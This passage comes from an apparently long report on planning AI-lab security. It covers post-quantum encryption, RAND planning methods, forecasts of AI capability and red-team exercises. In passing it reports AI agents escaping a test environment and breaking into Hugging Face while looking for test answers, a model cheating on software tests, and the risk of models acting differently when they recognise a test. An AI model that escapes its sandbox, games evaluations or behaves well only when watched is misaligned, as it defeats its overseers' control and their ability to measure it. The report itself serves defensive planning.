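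The list in the guidance is weak evidence for any of these readings, because the NSA had excluded many of the same algorithms for years. The companies' behaviour is better evidence that the discoveries are serious. Eight large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, jointly backed the government's call. WSVN reports that Prince cited "new information" when he moved Cloudflare's deadline from 2029 to 2027.

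Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* offers planners the most useful interpretation of the warning. Mozilla did not know what the discoveries were but understood that someone had made a substantial advance using ordinary computers. It decided to assume that well-resourced states might now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system. It called this an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets.

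That assumption may be wrong, but it is consistent with the official wording, which rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Frontier developers are among the high-value targets that a narrow threat would affect first, so an AI company has less reason than an ordinary business to be reassured by the joint statement.

New code-breaking methods also need protection. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* warns that thieves might steal them from the AI companies that discover them. Like other research ideas, such a method could be small enough to steal without exceeding a cap on outgoing data.

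### Why quantum-resistant algorithms can still fail

An algorithm counts as quantum-resistant if nobody knows an efficient way to break it, even with a quantum computer. Nobody has proved that such an attack is impossible. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Experts trust that these problems are hard because years of attempts to solve them efficiently have failed, but a new mathematical idea could still make them efficiently solvable on a quantum computer or an ordinary one.

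Anthropic has published two examples. In July it disclosed that it had used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, it published a quantum method for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An unreleased Claude model had helped find the method.

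The November method is "asymptotically" faster than earlier ones, meaning that it takes fewer steps once the problem is large enough. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2^*n* steps for a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^(500 + *n*/2). At size 2,000 the new attack is vastly faster, needing 2^1,500 steps rather than 2^2,000. At size 200 it needs 2^600 steps rather than 2^200, so nobody would use it.

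Anthropic's method would help an attacker only against keys far larger than those in real use. Three independent researchers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Anthropic said the result still lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards use. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. These positions are compatible, since a scheme can be safe at today's key sizes and still have less margin against new attack methods.

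It is unclear whether the NSA's warning had anything to do with this result. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA referred to several companies and that its guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's papers, advised organisations not to wait for better algorithms. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the group said that delay would prolong reliance on older systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break. The panel still expects others to improve the attack soon, and it asked NIST to standardise more algorithms based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

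Organisations can already use a hybrid, which combines two schemes so that an attacker must break both. The preferred option in Firefox is a hybrid of ML-KEM and a 256-bit elliptic curve. A weakness shared by both schemes would undo the benefit, so the review group recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

### Preparing to change algorithms again

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace an encryption algorithm quickly without rebuilding the systems that use it. To do this, an organisation needs an up-to-date inventory of where it uses encryption, a tested way to send out updates, and equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for a larger algorithm. Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler told MeriTalk that one measure of readiness is how quickly an organisation can respond when the recommended algorithms change.

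In Mosca's terms, agility reduces *y*. If a threat is four years away, an organisation that can replace its signatures in one year instead of seven will finish three years before the threat arrives rather than three years after. This makes agility more valuable than a better forecast of *z*, which may be impossible to produce when the relevant discoveries are secret. But agility doesn't protect traffic that spies have already recorded, so an organisation with long-lived secrets still has to move early.

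Organisations most need to catch up on signatures. Xataka cites a test of 40 well-known websites in which 37 used quantum-resistant methods to agree on keys and none used quantum-resistant signatures. Mozilla notes that no publicly trusted authority yet issues the certificates that websites would need. Adding a new signature is also not enough, because an attacker can still use forged signatures on a router or car that trusts the old algorithm.

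Hardware is the hardest part to change because a chip's root of trust, the component that checks the first software to run, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The NSA therefore wants operators to prioritize quantum-resistant roots of trust, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Stern's list includes LMS and XMSS for signing the first software to run. Both rely on hash functions instead of lattices, so a breakthrough against lattices would not necessarily affect them.

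The NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately. AI developers could do the same with older equipment, but they can avoid some of the problem in the data centres they are now planning. If a developer approves a chip whose root of trust accepts only one signature algorithm, and that algorithm later fails, the developer may have to replace every chip in the building.

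## Ways to test a roadmap against different futures

Officials set the encryption timetables to prepare for quantum computers, then had to warn about a different threat. Planners can't foresee every surprise, but they can work out in advance which ones would ruin a plan. RAND developed two methods that help. In assumption-based planning, planners look for the beliefs a plan depends on. In robust decision making, they compare several plans across many possible futures. Both methods suit the goal of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, because its date depends on a forecast of AI progress that may be wrong by years.

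### Five steps, first tried on the US Army

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army as the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that Army planners had extended current trends into a single expected future, which made little sense after the Soviet Union collapsed. Under the new method, planners start from an existing plan and look for what would make it fail.

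In assumption-based planning, planners first list the plan's assumptions about the future and keep the important ones, which would force a significant change of plan if they proved false. Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls these assumptions "load-bearing". Next, the planners mark the assumptions that a plausible event could overturn within the planning period. For each of these they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that would clearly show the assumption weakening. Finally, they choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of a dinner date, repairing an unreliable car beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

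Unstated assumptions tend to be the most dangerous. The RAND team found 23 assumptions behind the Army's draft battle doctrine, eight of which the Army had never written down. Among the examples the team published, only the unwritten assumptions were arguably critical to the doctrine. One was that American long-range weapons would work against future enemies.

To find out what might change, the team asked 16 RAND analysts and Army officers to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed what the experts thought could plausibly have changed. An AI company's security chief could try the same exercise with a three-year sleep, and might ask whether anyone else has the company's model weights.

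Dewar and colleagues also give a rule for deciding which actions can wait. An organisation can wait if it will get a warning early enough to act on, or if it could act fast enough after an assumption had failed. Otherwise it should consider acting now. A secure building that takes 36 months to build and test (the invented figure used earlier) needs 36 months' warning, and no measure of AI progress gives reliable warning that far ahead. The rule therefore supports starting with the slow items, as Thiergart and colleagues do in their draft standard.

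### The SL5 goal, assumption by assumption

Thiergart and colleagues make this analysis easier by publishing their open questions. The table applies the five steps to the main assumptions behind their goal:

| Assumption | Signpost that it is failing | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company needs SL5 before 2028 | AI completes month-long research tasks, or a company's research speeds up sharply | Delay the most dangerous models | Introduce interim protection now |
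| A prepared company can switch SL5 on within six months | Chips or staff vetting fall behind; a rehearsal overruns | Involve chip makers before designs are final | Prepare a smaller site that only runs finished models |
| Government will help where companies lack the powers | Agencies miss deadlines or get no money | Negotiate contracts and legal changes early | Let far fewer people near the weights |
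| Companies can screen out hostile data | Testers keep getting planted material through | Fund research on detection | Admit much less outside data |
| Defences against states will also contain a misbehaving model | Models break out of test environments | Train models to respect limits, and test whether they do | Plan monitoring into the secure network from the start |

The last signpost appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, and again in September. A planner using this table would have moved AI monitoring into the next version of the standard without waiting for more evidence.

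The assumption about government matters more than the draft's wording suggests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) claims that only the government has the authority and capabilities that SL5 requires. If that is right, a company could complete every step within its own power and still not reach SL5. The signpost for this assumption is discouraging, since the June 2026 memorandum told agencies to form security partnerships but gave them no new money.

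The draft also makes assumptions that its open questions don't cover. For instance, a company that moves into an SL5 facility will bring models and code from its present systems, which are reportedly at or just below SL3. If a state has already planted a backdoor in those systems, the company might carry it inside. The draft requires testing and signing of code in the Weight Enclaves, which would help, but a signature only confirms that the company approved the code, which could still contain a backdoor. A sensible precaution is to rebuild the most critical software from sources the company has checked, starting before the building is finished.

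Another unstated assumption is that someone will decide in time. To have SL5 working on 1 January 2028, a company with everything prepared must decide by July 2027. Its leaders would have to decide while the evidence was still disputed, and the harm to research would be immediate. They could agree now on which signposts they would use to make the decision.

### When the need might arise

Thiergart and colleagues tie SL5 to companies approaching fully automated AI research. Nobody directly measures how close companies are to that point, so a planner needs a proxy. One candidate is a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

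Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, because 12 × 2^3.8 is about 167. The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. METR estimated 89 days for models since 2024, later readings give about four months, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. The table adds a stricter test, a working year of 2,000 hours, which takes 7.4 doublings:

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
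|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | May 2030 |

If a company needs SL5 once its models can do a month's work, the target of 2028 or 2029 is too late at either of the faster rates. If it needs SL5 only once they can do a year's work, the target looks reasonable at four months per doubling. The choice of substitute therefore matters about as much as the growth rate, and measurement can't settle it because it depends on how valuable a model becomes to a thief at each stage.

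Under earlier forecasts, planners had more time. In March 2025, METR expected AI systems to reach a time horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). A company that relied on that forecast could have thought that reaching SL5 in 2028 was early.

The starting point is also uncertain. Lee gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". At the four-month rate, starting from 5 hours would delay the projected date for reaching a working month by about five months, from May to October 2027. Starting from 66 hours would bring it forward to July 2026.

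Later results suggest that 12 hours was a fair estimate. METR published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The increase from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September, when OpenAI released Astra, implies a doubling time of four months. If task length doubles every 3.6 months from Astra's release, it would reach a working month around April 2027.

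This agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck. METR had called values above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of the 228 tasks in its older set were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In the same evaluation, estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. The upper estimate already exceeds a working month.

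Dewar and colleagues warned in 1993 that a signpost might be the result of a deliberate attempt to mislead. They were thinking of enemies who send false messages, but an AI model creates a similar problem if it cheats on a test, or if it recognises the test and behaves unusually well. A planner should therefore never base an expensive decision on a single score.

### Why real research moves more slowly

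An AI model with a long time horizon may still be unable to run a research programme. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies can train models most easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and choosing a good research direction is much harder to check.

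Another METR experiment tested whether AI models can do research cost-effectively. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers had already made great progress. It then calculated the budget at which a human and the AI would achieve the same improvement, above which the human was cheaper. That budget ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up training by only 1% and 1.5%, though stronger models have appeared since.

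The most detailed case for slower progress is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam. He uses data on real tasks inside AI companies to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A common projection from benchmark scores is 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure.

Even so, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If real work lagged behind the benchmarks by a constant 20 months, the working-month date would move from May 2027 to about January 2029, inside the SL5 target. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the date even later.

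OpenAI's data also show signs of fast improvement. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and TechRadar notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

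AI can also greatly speed up research without replacing researchers. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

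Outsiders can't resolve this disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The cause of the faster progress matters less for security planning than the speed itself, because a company that makes two years of progress in one year has half as long to build its protection, whether the speed came from AI or a bigger budget.

The evidence of slower progress makes 2029 more plausible but doesn't rule out 2027. It also weakens the case for spending everything immediately, since a company might finish an expensive facility years before needing it.

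### A signpost that moved in three months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

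The revision makes a large difference to a company planning a two-year project. If the length of tasks that attackers' models can handle doubled every eight months, it would grow 8-fold by the end of the project, compared with about 34-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

If a company had decided in advance to bring its slow security projects forward once the doubling time fell below six months, the February estimate would have triggered that decision two months before Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos. But AISI made the estimate internally and published it only after Mythos and GPT-5.5 had appeared, so outsiders would have learned of it too late to prepare for either model. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to decide who will watch each signpost. For AI, planners should also agree on how quickly the watcher will report to them.

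AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The newer results are harder to interpret because the tests had become too easy. AISI's set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

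Meserole thinks the models' cyber abilities are on trend, based partly on a software test with a maximum score of 100%. Such a test can't reveal an acceleration as models approach the maximum, and he acknowledges that many public cyber benchmarks are close to this point. AISI's measure is the better guide to the rate of change because it can register larger improvements, although Mythos nearly reached its limit. Meserole is still right that a planner following the trend could have expected a dangerous model soon.

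In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version tested. The later version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had not released a new model between the two tests, so a company that checks its signposts only at major releases could miss an important change.

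### Choosing a plan without trusting a forecast

A company facing dates that range from 2027 to 2030 or later could pick the most likely one and plan for it. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call this "predict-then-act" and propose starting with a plan instead. Analysts use a computer to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for what the failures have in common. They then look for a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

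RAND tested a 25-year plan that a water agency in southern California had written without considering climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20% more than expected. The high costs came from three conditions occurring together: less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and larger climate effects on imported water. The agency could keep its first steps but review supply and demand every five years and change the plan if the gap grew too large. That alone cut the number of expensive futures to about 30.

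AI companies can copy this approach, but they would have to review their roadmaps much more often. A water shortage builds up over years, so a review every five years can catch it. A thief may copy a model in days, and AISI's estimate of the doubling time almost halved in three months. More frequent reviews would help only if the company had already prepared the measures it might need.

One way to compare plans is by regret, the extra cost of a plan compared with the best plan for the future that actually occurs. The figures below are invented. Each cost combines spending on security with the harm from a successful attack, which is 100 if the company needs SL5 and doesn't have it:

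| Plan | SL5 needed in 2027 | Needed in 2029 | Never needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare the slow items | 110 | 40 | 10 |
| Build everything now | 160 | 60 | 60 |

If the need arises in 2029, preparing is the cheapest plan, at 40. Waiting costs 100, so its regret is 60. Building everything now costs 60, because the company commits to designs too early and has to redo some of them, so its regret is 20. Doing this for every future gives:

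| Plan | Regret, 2027 | Regret, 2029 | Regret, never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Prepare the slow items | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Build everything now | 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 |

Preparing has by far the smallest maximum regret. But the regret figures don't show a serious problem in the 2027 future. Nobody can finish an SL5 facility in time, so every plan results in the full harm of 100. Waiting has no regret in that future only because the other plans cost more and leave the developer just as unprepared.

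The company therefore also needs interim protection. Suppose this costs 15 and halves the harm in 2027 but does nothing against the attackers of 2029. Any of the three plans could include it. Preparing with interim protection has a largest regret of 25, the lowest of any combination, compared with 45 without it.

RAND's controls for SL3 are an obvious candidate for interim protection. However, RAND estimates that a company that started in December 2026 would finish implementing them between June and December 2027, after the May 2027 date. Until it finished, the company would have to rely on measures that work within days or weeks, such as removing people's access to the weights or holding back its most capable model.

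The ranking also depends on the inputs. Suppose that the six-month switch-on fails, so a company that prepared the slow items still isn't protected in 2029. Its cost in that future rises from 40 to 140. The table gives the largest regrets after this change, and again if an attack also costs 300 instead of 100:

| Case | Wait | Prepare | Build now | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 60 | 10 | 60 | Prepare |
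| Switch-on fails | 40 | 80 | 60 | Wait |
| Switch-on fails and an attack costs 300 | 240 | 280 | 60 | Build now |

Two changes are enough to make each plan come out best in turn. The case for the task force's approach therefore depends heavily on whether companies can complete SL5 within six months of a decision. That assumption deserves more testing, and companies can test it without knowing anything about future AI.

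Comparing largest regrets also doesn't account for how likely each future is. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what someone would have to believe to reject a plan. With the original figures, preparing saves 60 over waiting if the need arises in 2029 and wastes 10 otherwise, so it is cheaper on average if the chance of a need in 2029 is above one in seven. An executive who rejects preparation must believe that the chance is lower, that the work will cost more than estimated, or that it won't be ready in time. Each of these beliefs is easier to debate than when research will be automated.

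### How the AI 2027 scenario compares with events

Planners can also write a detailed story of one possible future and compare it with events as they happen. The best-known example is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In early 2026, OpenBrain's security is at RAND's SL2, and it is working towards SL3 but has barely begun to build defences against states.

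| In the scenario | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early 2026: the leading company is at SL2 and working towards SL3 | OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3 |
| January 2027: the company finds that its newest model, if it escaped, could hack into servers and copy itself | July 2026: OpenAI's agents escape a test and break into Hugging Face |
| February 2027: Chinese spies steal the model's weights | No public evidence that a state has stolen a leading model's weights |

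The scenario's prediction about security levels was close. It was fairly easy to make, because it mostly required companies to keep underinvesting in security, but a planner who believed it would have been right.

Dangerous behaviour appeared earlier in reality than in the story. OpenAI's agents broke out six months before the fictional company made its discovery, but they were looking for answers to a test, which is a different task from making lasting copies of themselves. The theft in the story was still two months away, and a successful one might stay secret for years.

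Commentators disagree about whether AI itself is ahead of the scenario. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's finding at Anthropic puts research acceleration several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems improving their successors.) Naam says the original forecast overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. Both could be right, since AI can speed up a laboratory by helping with many short tasks even if it can't manage a long project alone.

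A single scenario can't show how likely its events are, and readers may remember its correct predictions more easily than its wrong ones. It is more useful as a source of specific situations to prepare for. For example, a security team could take the February theft and work out, hour by hour, who would notice it and what they would do.

### What exercises and red teams can test

In a tabletop exercise, people act out a crisis in a meeting room, taking the roles of those who would have to respond. Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI, is one of the better documented examples. Players represent the leaders of governments and AI companies and make decisions over several rounds, while facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators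 who ran 43 games over four years.

Cybersecurity repeatedly played a critical role in the games. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust, and unexpected crises sometimes dramatically changed the course of AI development. A roadmap therefore needs to account for how security decisions interact with diplomacy and competition. A company with a good plan for protecting its model weights may still abandon it when a rival appears to be ahead.

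Running more games wouldn't remove the limits of these findings. Facilitators decide whether a theft succeeds, so the games can't be used to estimate how often a real one would. The patterns also come from the facilitators' own observations, the game's rules encourage certain choices, and players face no real consequences for taking risks.

Exercises are better at exposing confusion about who does what than at finding software flaws. A two-hour exercise about a test that goes wrong might have revealed that the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage had not heard about the agents' message board, but it would not have found the flaws that the agents used to get out.

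Red teams can find such flaws because they attack real systems, as OpenAI's testing agents did before training restarted in October. But a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, it could be as high as 3%. These figures also assume the real attacker is no better than the testers, which is doubtful for a state with secret tools or for a future model.

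Neither method can establish when a company will need SL5, but companies could use them to test the six-month switch-on, since the comparison of plans depends so much on it. A company could pick a date, move one finished model into an isolated site, and have its own staff run it there while a red team attacks. The first attempt would probably take longer than planned. Anthropic already has a prototype isolated environment, so it could rehearse this on a small scale without waiting for a new building.
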